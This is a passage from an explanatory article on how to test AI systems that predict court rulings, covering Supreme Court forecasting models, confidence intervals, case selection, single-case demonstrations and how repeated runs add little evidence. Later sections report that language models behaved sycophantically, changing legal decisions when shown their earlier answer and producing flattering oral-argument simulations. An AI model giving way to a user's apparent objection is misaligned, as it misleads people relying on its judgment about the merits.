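| FantasySCOTUS crowd | about 80% | 76% |
| Katz and colleagues' model, rerun | 68% | 75% |
| The same, using only facts known at argument | 68% | 73% |
| Ruger and colleagues' model, rerun | 68% | 72% |
| Always "reverse" | 65% | 73% |

The crowd predicted votes more accurately than the model but was less accurate on case outcomes. This is possible because a method can get most of the votes in a case right and still miss the outcome if it mispredicts the justices who decide the majority, as Feldman (2026) explains in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*

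The risk that the models saw the outcomes in training is lower here than in most tests. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, before the term began, so its original training data could not have included the rulings. Stiglitz describes the other language models only as "frontier" models, and if any of them had trained on text from 2025, its descriptions of what was at stake could have reflected who won. The effect would be largest in famous cases such as the one on the TikTok ban.

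Stiglitz's test is a held-out test rather than a forecast, because the results already existed when he finished the model. He says he tried various ways of extracting features, and that fixing one fault in the training data raised accuracy by two to four percentage points. He does not say whether he measured that gain on the 2024 term, where it would amount to one or two of the 56 cases.

Stiglitz has also been posting live forecasts for the October 2025 term on a public research log. His article is dated April 2026, before the Court had finished deciding that term's cases, and gives no score for these forecasts.

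### How uncertain is 82%?

The 82% means 46 of 56 cases. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true accuracies that are reasonably compatible with such a result. One standard way to calculate it, the Wilson interval, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured accuracy, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96. With p = 0.821 and n = 56, the formula gives 0.801 ± 0.099, or about 70% to 90%. The same calculation for the other forecasters gives:

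| October 2024 term | Cases right | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's model | 46 of 56 | 82% | 70–90% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 42 of 55 | 76% | 64–86% |
| Always "reverse" | 41 of 56 | 73% | 60–83% |

The model's interval includes both the crowd's score and the score for always guessing "reverse". Overlapping intervals do not settle the comparison, because the forecasters faced almost the same cases, and a case that is easy for one is usually easy for the others. Counting the cases on which they differ is a better way to compare them.

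Stiglitz breaks down the accuracy of his model and the crowd by how the justices divided. Of the 54 cases covered, the model got 44 right and the crowd 42, a difference far too small to show that the model is the better forecaster. The counts are also slightly uncertain, because the breakdown implies that the model missed three unanimous decisions, while the text lists five by name.

His figures also allow a comparison with always guessing reversal. The model predicted that the Court would affirm in nine cases and was right in seven. It predicted reversal in the other 47, so it got seven cases right that the constant guess got wrong, and two wrong that the constant guess got right. If each of the nine were a coin toss, a result at least that good would happen about 9% of the time. The model can probably identify some of the rulings the Court will affirm, but one term is not enough to be confident.

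The vote figures are less certain than they would be with 501 independent votes, because the votes in a case are linked. A model that gets the outcome of a unanimous case wrong will usually get many of its votes wrong. The margin of error on 74% would be about four points if every vote were independent and 11 if the nine votes in a case always moved together. The true margin is somewhere between, so the crowd's lead of about six points on votes is uncertain too.

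Stiglitz accepts that the sample is small. He argues that the term was not unusually easy, because the older models scored about as well on it as they had in their published tests. He also points out that the crowd could wait for more information. Both points are fair, and the second means the model might do better against players who had to make their final predictions when argument ended.

### Calibration

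Stiglitz also reports Brier scores, which measure the error in the model's probabilities, so lower is better. The model scored 0.17 on votes and 0.16 on cases. He compares the vote score with the 0.35 earned by a forecaster who is certain of a reversal every time, which is a very weak baseline. A forecaster who gave every case a 73% chance of reversal would have scored about 0.20, only about 0.04 worse than the model.

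He also sorted the vote forecasts into ten bands (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on) and compared the probabilities in each band with how often the justices voted to reverse. The average gap was 5.8 percentage points, which is good. There were too few cases to use more than three bands for case outcomes, and the gap there was about nine points.

The model was right in every case where it was at least 75% confident. Stiglitz does not give the number of such cases, but reports that the probabilities roughly follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.15, which implies about 14. A forecaster who is wrong one time in ten would get all 14 right about 23% of the time, so the perfect record is encouraging but does not show that confident forecasts are always right.

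### What oral argument adds

Stiglitz trained a second version of the model without transcripts of oral argument to measure what the model learns from them. Accuracy fell from 74% to 70% on votes and from 82% to 71% on cases. The second version correctly predicted three of the Court's 15 affirmances, compared with seven for the full model.

Without the transcripts, the model got 40 cases right, one fewer than always guessing "reverse" would have. Most of the decisions a forecast could help with are made before oral argument, such as whether to ask the Court to hear the case, which points to put in the brief, and whether to settle. On this evidence, the model was no more accurate than a rule of thumb at that stage, though its probabilities may still have been useful.

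With the transcripts, accuracy rose by ten points or more for Sonia Sotomayor, Ketanji Brown Jackson and Neil Gorsuch, and hardly changed or fell slightly for Samuel Alito, Clarence Thomas, Amy Coney Barrett and Brett Kavanaugh. Each justice cast about 56 votes, so ten points is five or six votes, and some of these differences may be due to chance. But they partly match Muzyka's own experience. He listens for friendly questions, because justices rarely ask them of the side they will vote against, and finds Sotomayor, Jackson and Alito the easiest to read. The model's results fit his view of Sotomayor and Jackson, but not of Alito.

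Predictions based on oral argument can also be wrong. In *Chatrie v. United States*, the police had used a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data on phones that were in an area at a certain time. Feldman recounts that after the argument, the Associated Press thought the Court was inclined to allow such warrants. The Court then ruled 6–3 in Chatrie's favour that obtaining his location records was a search.

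While Chatrie's case was pending, the National Law Review published forecasts from three legal AI products, CoCounsel, Harvey and Protégé. Its contributors had given the products the case materials after the argument. All three correctly predicted a reversal in Chatrie's favour, but their vote counts, 5–4 from two products and 7–2 from the third, were wrong. The forecasts were properly recorded, but one case cannot show how often the products are right, and the three predictions are not independent tests because the products received the same documents.

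### Language models on the 2025 term

In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued merits case of the October 2025 term, so they could not select easy cases. All four models came out before the term began, so their original training could not have included the rulings. The models could still have seen the rulings if they had access to later web pages.

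The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but Stillwell and Harrington conclude that the usual measures overstated the models' ability. Much of the accuracy on individual votes came from the Court's ordinary ideological split between six justices appointed by Republican presidents and three appointed by Democratic ones.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that in ten cases the Court splits 6–3 on ideological lines four times, always for the conservative side. The other six decisions are unanimous, three for the conservative side and three for the liberal side. A program that always predicts the ideological split gets all nine votes right in each of the four split cases, six votes in each unanimous conservative win and three in each unanimous liberal win:

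4 × 9 + 3 × 6 + 3 × 3 = 63 of 90 votes, or 70%

The program also gets seven of the ten outcomes right. Its only input is which side is conservative, yet its accuracy on votes is close to the 72% that Katz and colleagues reported for two centuries of decisions.

Stillwell and Harrington also found that the models predicted too many ideologically divided decisions. This happened most in politically prominent cases that the Court later decided on narrow, often technical grounds. Stiglitz saw a similar mistake in his own model. In *Thompson v. United States*, the question was whether a law against false statements also covers misleading ones. The model predicted that Alito and Thomas would vote to uphold the conviction, probably because they are usually unsympathetic to criminal defendants. Both voted to reverse, perhaps because they read statutes literally and the law uses only the word "false".

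This tendency causes many errors because unanimous decisions are common. In Stiglitz's breakdown of the 2024 term, 23 of the 54 cases were 9–0 and nine were 6–3. His model predicted 86% of the votes correctly in the 6–3 cases and 75% in the unanimous ones.

Prominent cases can be easier to predict than others. Stiglitz's model was right in nine out of ten cases decided in June, when the Court releases many of its most controversial rulings, and in two out of three decided from March to May. Muzyka also finds technical cases about statutes harder to predict than famous constitutional ones. A contest that covers only famous cases may therefore make its forecasters look more accurate than they would over a whole term.

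The Economist began using SCOTUSbot, a forecasting tool, in the summer of 2025. Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge* (2025) invited the public to compete with the tool's language models on some of the most consequential cases of the 2025 term. The forecasts are recorded, and having people answer the same questions as the models is a good design, but the selected cases are not representative of the cases the Court decides.

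The Economist's *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump* included a SCOTUSbot forecast that Trump would lose 8–1 in the case on his attempt to restrict birthright citizenship. The administration did lose, but the winner was fairly easy to predict. Feldman cites a newspaper analysis from before the argument that rated the administration's chances as extremely low, and says that the exact line-up of justices was harder to foresee.

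Sotomayor has said that such forecasts show the Court is "way too predictable", according to the Washington Examiner. Stiglitz's model predicted her votes and Jackson's most accurately, at 86%, and Alito's least accurately, at 67%.

Stiglitz also cites a 2026 paper by Amit Haim and colleagues in which language models, prompted without further training, got 76% to 82% of the 2023 term's cases right, compared with 83% for the crowd. Those rulings came out by the summer of 2024, so the score is a backtest for any model with training data from after that date.

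### Forecasts in Strasbourg

The website JURI SAYS predicts decisions of the European Court of Human Rights from the Court's early summaries of complaints, which comes close to real forecasting. But the site groups its predictions by the month in which the Court decided the cases, so its published accuracy of 75% is best treated as the result of a held-out test repeated every month. The developers could produce recorded forecasts by publishing a dated prediction when each complaint appears and leaving it unchanged until the Court rules.

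A newer Strasbourg test has weaker protection against leaked outcomes. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts of freedom-of-expression cases published from April 2025 onwards and asked whether the Court had found a violation. The model's training data ran to the end of August 2025, so it may have included some of the rulings, and the researchers found in early experiments that models did remember cases, especially famous ones. The facts came from the final judgments, and the model also received the list of precedents that the Court had cited in its reasoning.

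Even with this help, GPT-5.4 got 17 or 18 of 22 cases right, depending on the instructions. Always answering "violation" would have been right in 17. The 95% interval for 18 out of 22 runs from 61% to 93%, so the test is too small to show whether the model is much better than that baseline or no better at all.

The researchers were more interested in the model's reasoning, which three senior law students compared with the Court's. Instructions written by a legal expert raised the average rating for thoroughness from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5, but the model predicted one fewer case correctly. A more thorough analysis may therefore not come with a more accurate forecast, although a change of one case in 22 is too small to show that the two are unrelated.

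### Newer forecasting systems

Most of the language models in these court tests date from 2025 or earlier, and AI forecasting has improved quickly since. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, such as who will win an election. The best AI forecasters are usually specialised systems built around a language model, and he puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind them.

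*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) reports much weaker results. It tested six models on prediction-market questions that resolved after the models' training ended, and even the best barely beat always predicting the base rate. The models had no internet access and received no examples, whereas a specialised system can search for recent evidence. The two findings are therefore compatible, and they suggest that a court forecaster would gain a lot from reading the briefs, the argument and the news.

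It is not yet clear how far the success on general questions carries over to courts. Alexander lists as an open problem how performance declines on less traditional kinds of question. A court ruling, like an election, has a date and a definite result, but a routine appeal usually gets far less public discussion for a system to search. Recorded forecasts from the newest systems for a full Supreme Court term, including the dull cases, would answer this for that court.

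### The disputes that never reach a ruling

Even excellent forecasts of the Supreme Court would say little about disputes in general, because the cases that courts decide are not a random sample. In 1984 George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained why. A claimant will accept any settlement worth more than the expected award minus the cost of going to trial. A defendant will pay anything up to the expected award plus their own costs. The two ranges fail to overlap, and the case goes to trial, only when:

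(claimant's estimate of winning − defendant's estimate of the claimant winning) × award > total costs of trial

If the award would be £100,000 and a trial would cost the two sides £30,000 in total, they will go to trial only if the claimant's estimate of the chance of winning is more than 30 percentage points above the defendant's. When a claim is nearly certain to succeed, both sides usually realise this, and their estimates are too close together for a trial. Disagreements that large are most likely when the claim could go either way. So the cases that reach judgment tend to be the close ones, and claimants should win about half of them, whatever the legal rule. The 50% figure depends on conditions, including that the parties can predict fairly well and have equal amounts at stake. A defendant who faces prison, for example, may fight on with a very weak case.

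The Supreme Court further filters cases by choosing which ones to hear, and it tends to choose rulings it wants to overturn. Stiglitz used his model to test whether the resulting cases are close. The model's average predicted probability of reversal was 65%, and very few cases looked like certain losses for either side. He concludes that the results largely support Priest and Klein after accounting for the Court's preference for reversing.

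This inference is flawed because probabilities can cluster in the middle when cases are close or when the model has limited information. A model that gave every case the base rate would also never predict a certain loss for either side. Good calibration does not distinguish the two explanations. The timing also doesn't fit the theory, because the model's probabilities take the oral argument into account, whereas the parties decided whether to settle long before it.

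The same selection affects any model that learns from judgments. Suppose there are 300 claims for unpaid bills in which the customer has signed an admission of the debt. In 280 of them the customer pays without a judgment. The other 20 go to court because of another problem, such as a claim filed too late, and the claimant wins ten. A model trained on these judgments would give a new claimant with a signed admission a 50% chance of winning, although 290 of the 300 claimants were paid or won in court. The model could still score very well on later judgments, because they come from the same unusual group.

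The Supreme Court's cases are among the hardest in the legal system, so an accuracy of 82% there might understate how well a similar model would do on routine appeals. But the Supreme Court is easier to study than other courts because the same nine justices hear nearly every case, and their questions and votes are public. In the US federal appeals courts, panels of three judges hear most cases, and Stiglitz notes that some of these courts do not reveal the panel's members until the morning of the argument. A model that relies on knowing the judges would have little information until then.

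Forecasts that people trust may further change which cases reach judgment. Stiglitz expects accurate predictions to bring the parties' estimates of the outcome closer together, leading to more settlements and leaving courts with fewer and harder cases. Later models would then have fewer decisions to learn from, and their accuracy could fall.

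## Demonstrations on a single case

A one-instance demonstration shows that a system answered well in a single case, no matter how many times someone ran that case. The correct predictions of *Chatrie* by the three legal products are one example. Others come from law professors and practising advocates, and some have reached a wide audience. After GPT-4o decided one war-crimes appeal in an experiment, the Washington Post wrote that legally irrelevant factors seem to sway judges in general more easily than they sway AI, as quoted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*.

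Demonstrations on a single case persuade people because a reader can follow the whole case and compare the answers with what a good lawyer would say, which nobody can do with a table of 28,000 decisions. People also know from experience that a lawyer who handles one hard case brilliantly will probably handle the next one well. That inference is riskier for language models, whose performance is less consistent. People also rarely publish demonstrations that failed. If five people each used one case to test a program that predicted outcomes by tossing a coin, there would be a 97% chance that at least one of them had a success to report.

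### What one correct answer is worth

If a system correctly predicts the outcome of one case, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from 2.5% to 100%. The lower end is 2.5% because a system with that accuracy has a 2.5% chance of predicting any one case correctly, which is the cutoff for inclusion in the interval.

One success also does little to separate a good model from a simple rule. In the hundred appeals used earlier to explain the measures, always guessing "petitioner" was right 66% of the time. A model with a true accuracy of 80% is only slightly more likely to get a randomly chosen case right, so a correct answer favours the model by a factor of

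0.80 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 1.2

Someone who initially thought the system was equally likely to be the 80% model or the constant guess should now put the chance that it is the model at 55%. It would take 16 correct answers in a row to raise the odds to 20 to 1 in the model's favour. An 80% model also makes mistakes, each of which divides those odds by 1.7, so reaching 20 to 1 would typically take about 60 cases.

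A single case can disprove a claim that something is impossible. For example, one good transcript would refute the claim that no program could give coherent answers to a Supreme Court justice. But estimating how often a system will be right requires many cases.

### One appeal in four versions

The most careful experiment of this kind is Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2026). It repeated a study by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn in which 31 US federal judges decided an appeal adapted from a real case at the International Criminal Tribunal for the Former Yugoslavia. The trial court had convicted Momčilo Perišić, the Yugoslav army's chief of general staff, of aiding and abetting crimes by the Bosnian Serb army. The main issue in the appeal was whether the prosecution had to prove that he "specifically directed" his support towards the crimes.

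Spamann and Klöhn made four versions of the case by varying the defendant and the precedent. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped to run a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. Each judge received one of two real precedents. Under one, specific direction was unnecessary, which supported affirming the conviction, and under the other, it was necessary, which supported reversing it. Spamann and Klöhn later gave the same case to 91 students.

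Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o the same agreed facts, briefs and statute. The trial judgment was too long for the model, at about 229,000 tokens against a limit of 128,000, so GPT-4o worked from its own summaries of the judgment and the precedent. They ran each version 25 times with different random seeds (numbers meant to fix the model's random choices), making 100 runs. Their reported figures imply that each group affirmed the conviction at these rates:

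| Defendant | Precedent supports | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Affirming | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Unsympathetic | Affirming | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Sympathetic | Reversing | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Unsympathetic | Reversing | 72% | 88% | 61% |

The judges were much more likely to affirm the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant. GPT-4o's decisions, like the students', depended on the precedent and showed no significant effect of sympathy. Posner and Saran therefore call the model a formalist, meaning that it applies legal rules and disregards everything else. They don't conclude that it is the better judge, since the same reasoning would suggest that students are better judges than professionals.

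GPT-4o affirmed in about 76% of its runs when the precedent supported reversal, compared with 98% when it supported affirming. The precedent influenced its decisions, but affirming was its most common answer in all four versions of the case. Posner therefore overstated the result when he said, in a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, that the AI "simply followed the law". Affirming against the precedent was not a legal error, because the precedents were persuasive and not binding. Posner and Saran suggest that the model may lean towards affirming because most real appeals end that way.

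Repeated runs were necessary to find the effect of precedent. Running each version once would have had a 55% chance of producing four affirmances (1 × 0.96 × 0.80 × 0.72), and the precedent would then have appeared to make no difference.

The design is good for showing cause and effect within the case. Only the two details differ between versions, so the 22-point difference in rates must come from them or from chance, and chance is a poor explanation for a difference that large. Published judgments can't isolate this effect because sympathetic defendants differ from unsympathetic ones in many other ways. The judges' written reasons don't reveal it either, since none of the 31 judges mentioned sympathy.

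Posner and Saran give several reasons for using one controlled case instead of many published ones. Published judgments leave out the factual record and usually some of the briefs, contain a lot of irrelevant detail, and come from the minority of disputes that do not settle. The ruling may also have been in a model's training data. The Spamann and Klöhn study also had the advantage of providing human decisions on the same case materials.

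These are good reasons, but the findings about the judges also come from one case. The 31 judges are a small sample, and the gap between them and GPT-4o is statistically significant in only one of the four versions, in which about ten judges took part. Posner and Saran have since repeated a second experiment, in which 61 judges decided which state's law governed the damages from a car accident. The first experiment was newsworthy because sympathy influenced the judges, but neither sympathy nor the law had a detectable influence on the judges in the second. The language models mostly followed the law again, so the evidence for their formalism now covers two cases.

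### What one hundred runs are worth

The 100 runs are good evidence of how often GPT-4o affirms when it reads these papers, but very weak evidence of how it would decide other appeals. Posner and Saran recognise this, and write that their statistics describe the "stability and conditional responsiveness of a single model" and not a population of independent decision-makers.

A formula from survey sampling puts a number on the difference:

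effective number of independent runs = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the number of runs on one case, and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same case. If ρ is 0, two runs on the same case are no more alike than runs on different cases, and each run counts as an independent observation. If ρ is 1, a case always gets the same answer, and a hundred runs count as one.

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured ρ for seven language models that judged whether answers to reasoning questions were correct. On the part of their data with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten runs were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For 100 runs, the same values give

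100 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.50) = 1.98

100 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.93) = 1.07

With these values, 100 runs on one appeal give about as much information on a model's behaviour in other appeals as one run on each of one or two appeals. More runs wouldn't help, because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ. Even two correct answers in two cases would leave a 95% interval for the model's accuracy of 16% to 100%.

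These values of ρ come from a different task and from fairly small models. Posner and Saran's experiment can't be used to estimate ρ, because it used one case and measuring how much cases differ takes at least two. But the conclusion does not depend on the exact value. For 100 runs on one case to be as informative as even ten cases, ρ would have to be about 0.09, far below any value Zhang and Martinez found.

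Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found similarly high correlations when they ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems. For the median model, unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval for its score by at most 14%.

Posner and Saran also reran their experiment later with the same seeds. The effects of precedent and sympathy did not change significantly, but 24 of the 100 individual decisions did. About 20 would have changed if the seeds had no effect and the model had answered afresh at the rates in the table, so the seeds seem to have made no practical difference. A litigant would care about the individual decisions, which were not reproducible.

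### Other instructions and other models

Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges by changing its instructions. When they told it to take sympathy into account, as real judges often do, sympathy still had no significant effect, but the effect of precedent disappeared. When they told it to apply legal realism or one of four other judicial philosophies, it affirmed every time and changed only its explanation.

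Posner and Saran also asked the model to act as a legal scholar and say whether the trial court was right. The effect of precedent became stronger, and the effect of sympathy became significant. They describe this as more like a human judge, but they also report that the model was more likely to endorse the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, the opposite of what the judges did.

In another variation, they asked GPT-4o to predict how many of 25 judges would affirm. Only this part of the experiment tests legal judgment prediction, as opposed to deciding a case, and the model did badly. It answered 18 for three of the versions and 17 for the fourth, or about 70% each time, while the real judges' affirmance rates ranged from 40% to 100%. Those rates are imprecise because there were so few judges, but the model's forecasts barely responded to details that had changed its own decisions.

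The results with other models were less consistent. Posner and Saran ran 14 more tests, with GPT-4o at two other temperature settings, which control how random the output is, and six other models at two temperatures each. In 12 of the 14, the model's affirmance rates were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Even so, Gemini 3 Pro's rates differed from the students' by 33 points on average and from the judges' by about 60.

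GPT-4.1 was the exception, and its results depended on the temperature setting. At 0.7, it was more likely to reverse when the precedent supported affirming. At 1.0, the precedent had the expected effect, and sympathy also had an effect.

Sympathy had an effect in four of the eight tests in which the model read the full documents, once in the opposite direction from the judges. Posner and Saran think the summaries given to GPT-4o probably removed the subtle signs of the defendant's character. This is unlikely, because by their own description those signs were only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full. The summaries covered the trial judgment and the precedent. Differences between the models are a more likely explanation.

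Those differences can be very large. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes a study of 158,388 answers from five AI systems to the classic question of whether someone should break a contract when a more profitable opportunity comes up and they can fully compensate the other side. In the basic version of the test, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract in 100% of its answers and Claude Opus 4.1 in only 3.9%. Either model would look highly reliable to someone who tested it alone, but its answers would not show what AI systems in general recommend.

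### Claude answers the justices

In *Automating oral argument* (July 2025), the appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky described testing Claude Opus 4 on one of his own cases, *Williams v. Reed*. He had argued the case, which concerned state procedural barriers to federal civil rights claims, before the US Supreme Court the previous October. He gave the model the briefs, the key precedents and some advice on advocacy, and asked it to answer the questions the justices had asked him. He then spliced the answers, read by a synthetic voice, into the Court's recording. He concluded that a robot lawyer would be an above-average Supreme Court advocate.

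The demonstration tests advocacy, not prediction. Claude did not forecast the ruling, and an advocate can answer every question well and still lose. The demonstration also has gaps as a test of advocacy. The justices' follow-up questions responded to Unikowsky's answers, and the justices would have asked Claude different ones. Unikowsky left out a couple of questions that made no sense after Claude's answers, and he tidied the transcript and the audio. He was also the main evaluator of his own demonstration, although he published both recordings so that others could compare them.

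He argues that the advantages he saw in the trial would carry over to other cases, because Claude reads quickly, knows the record and never gets nervous. He also asked it for three ways in which the Twenty-First Amendment, which ended Prohibition and has nothing to do with *Williams*, supported his side. Claude was reluctant at first because the amendment was irrelevant, but it gave three when he insisted, and he doubts that he could have done better in six hours. He argues that a system that can handle such a hard question should answer ordinary ones more easily, just as a computer that multiplies 100-digit numbers can multiply two-digit ones.

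The comparison with arithmetic is weak. A computer uses the same procedure for long and short numbers, but improvising an argument from an irrelevant amendment is a different skill from understanding the point of a justice's question. Unikowsky acknowledges that Claude misunderstood a few of the real questions.

He had run a larger test a year earlier. Marginal Revolution's *Claude 3 for SCOTUS?* (2024) quotes his account of giving Claude 3 Opus the briefs in all 37 argued cases that the Supreme Court had decided so far that term and asking it to decide them. It agreed with the Court in 27, or 73%. This is far better evidence than the *Williams* trial because he did not choose the cases and each one has a known outcome. But the result is much less striking, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 85% and always guessing "reverse" is right in about 63% of cases in a typical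 term. The FantasySCOTUS crowd got 83% right over that whole term, though its players could also hear the arguments.

Unikowsky called Claude's results "otherworldly", partly because he often found its reasoning more persuasive than the Court's in the ten cases where the two disagreed. That is a reasonable opinion about legal quality, but it would be useless as a test of prediction, because if every disagreement might be the Court's mistake, no answer could count against the model.

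In 2026, when Unikowsky argued an arbitration case before the Supreme Court, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy noted that he had made headlines for his work on AI. It called the automated argument in *Williams* his most ambitious project and urged readers to listen to the recording.

### A second trial and a false premise

Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, repeated Unikowsky's experiment with newer models and a different case, *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, heard by a federal appeals court in Washington. The answers were just as impressive. When asked to distinguish a precedent on Americans' right to receive speech from abroad, the model immediately gave arguments that the government's lawyer had made only after a judge pressed him. Because the model was newer, its training data may have included the oral argument or the ruling, which could have helped it.

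They also found a serious weakness. One question cited a national security precedent for a holding it did not contain, and the model accepted the claim and reasoned from it. A lawyer who did that in court could concede a point that the law does not require them to concede. Unikowsky's trial might never have revealed this weakness because it used only the questions the justices asked.

Ho and Martin then had a model write questions the judges might ask. At a conference, they put one of these questions next to a real one, and the audience could not agree on which one a judge had asked. Across a larger set of questions, though, the model gave each issue about as much attention as the briefs did, while judges often ask about what the parties have avoided.

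*Facts & Fictions* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, found similar problems in AI systems that simulate oral argument. The simulators were sycophantic, and their questions were much less varied than those of real justices. They also almost never asked hypothetical questions, which justices commonly use to test how far an argument goes, and a single convincing question would not have revealed this.

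Ho and Martin propose that the judiciary run its own secure testing environment, where judges and their staff could compare the leading models and study their failures before relying on them. Stanford runs a similar platform for nearly 40,000 students, faculty and staff with only one or two full-time engineers and some part-time help. Such a platform would make it easy to put the same questions to several models, but it would produce evidence about accuracy only if the courts also recorded the answers and compared them with later rulings.

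### How much depends on the advocate

All 100 of GPT-4o's runs on the war-crimes appeal used the same two briefs, so the experiment could not show how a better argument from one side would have affected the result. Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured this effect in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*. They used 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty model versions, including some of the same models, then acted as judges and decided each case after reading one argument per side, each written by a different model.

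The stronger advocate in a pair won 58% to 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and more than 90% of the time. The researchers assigned the sides at random, so each advocate would have won half its trials if the quality of the advocacy made no difference.

Some of this is desirable, because judges are supposed to respond to good arguments and the outcomes of real cases partly depend on the lawyers. But the order of the arguments has no legal significance. When Suttle and Lillis swapped the parties and their arguments, the decision changed in 11% of trials for the most stable model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in 58% for the least stable, a small version of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

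Given only the facts and the legal question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time. When it read both sides' arguments, swapping their order changed its decision in 18% of trials. Repeating the same prompt would not reveal this sensitivity to order, so a lawyer who ran one prompt ten times and got the same answer each time could easily mistake that consistency for confidence in the merits of the case.

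Showing a model its own earlier answer also affected how often it changed its decision. Suttle and Lillis asked each model to decide a case without any arguments, then gave it an argument for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11% of trials when the prompt contained only the case and the new argument, and in 55% when the prompt also included its first answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, since the second prompt reads like a user objecting to the model's answer. GPT-5.1 was less likely to change its decision when it saw its earlier answer.

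The 15 cases were difficult by design, and competing arguments probably matter less in a routine case with a clear answer. But demonstrations tend to use difficult cases because they are more impressive, and a different brief or order is most likely to change the result in those cases.

### One court, one period, one split

Studies with thousands of cases can have the same problem at a larger scale. Suppose a model's accuracy averages 70% across courts but varies from court to court, with a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. That corresponds to a ρ of only 0.02 between cases from the same court. A researcher tests the model on 10,000 cases from one court:

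10,000 ÷ (1 + 9,999 × 0.02) ≈ 50

The test measures accuracy in that court very precisely. For courts in general, it provides as much evidence as about 50 cases, each from a different court, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way.

A single test period is risky for the same reason. In the Strasbourg comparison between final judgments and earlier summaries, one model scored 28 points higher on the judgments than on the summaries in 2019, but slightly lower in 2020. Studies of 2019 alone and 2020 alone would have reached very different conclusions about hindsight. A single random split adds another source of luck, because the same model's scores on two test sets of 200 cases from the same court and years will typically differ by three or four points.

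*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' responses, explains how to use generalizability theory to plan for several sources of variation at once. Researchers first score every item with every combination of prompt and model, running each combination repeatedly. They estimate how much of the variation comes from each source, then calculate how dependable an average over a given number of prompts, models and runs would be. For court decisions, the items would be cases, and the design would also need to include courts and periods. The tutorial notes that the method shows only whether scores generalise. Showing that they measure the right thing requires separate evidence, which for a prediction system means comparing its predictions with real decisions.

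The high correlation between runs affects how a researcher should spend a limited budget. With the median ρ of 0.74 that Zhou and colleagues measured on programming problems, 100 runs are worth very different amounts depending on how many cases they cover:

| Cases | Runs per case | Worth this many independent cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 25 | 5 |
| 20 | 5 | 25 |
| 50 | 2 | 57 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 |

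If the number of runs is fixed, running each case once is the best use of them. But runs are cheap, and legal cases are expensive to prepare because someone has to collect the briefs and perhaps wait for the ruling. Zhou and colleagues calculate that if a new problem costs about 90 times as much as a run, five runs per problem is the best use of money. They recommend starting with two or three, which is enough to estimate how much the answers vary, and spending most of the remaining budget on more problems. They also warn against treating all the runs as independent, which on their data made the intervals for new problems about half as wide as they should have been.

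A useful replication of the war-crimes experiment would therefore need more appeals rather than more seeds, perhaps 30 or 40 from several areas of law, chosen by a fixed rule. The precedent and the defendant's character would be altered in the same way in each. Several models would decide every appeal, with more than one wording of the instructions and with the briefs in both orders. Comparing the models with judges would be the hardest part, because few judges are willing to take part in experiments. A replication of Unikowsky's trial would need lawyers to grade both sets of answers across many arguments without knowing which came from the model.

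Researchers can do some of this with existing materials. Posner and Saran offer their full replication package on request, and Suttle and Lillis have published their code, data and prompts. The models may be harder to obtain. Suttle and Lillis used Gemini 3 Pro in their main experiment, but Google withdrew that version before they tested the effect of argument order, so they had to rerun the original prompts on its successor.

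## How much evidence each use of a prediction needs

How much testing a prediction system needs depends on how people use its output and who is harmed when it is wrong. Automated decisions need more testing than research datasets, where mistakes do little harm, because a wrong decision can make someone lose their home or job.

### Five uses, from research to automated decisions

Researchers use models to sort thousands of judgments or to study how courts behave. If they only want to record outcomes, as in the Dutch eviction study, the finished judgment is the right input. Mistakes mainly affect the researchers and their readers, who can correct them later. A hand-checked sample of labels, error rates for each outcome, and public data and code would be enough evidence.

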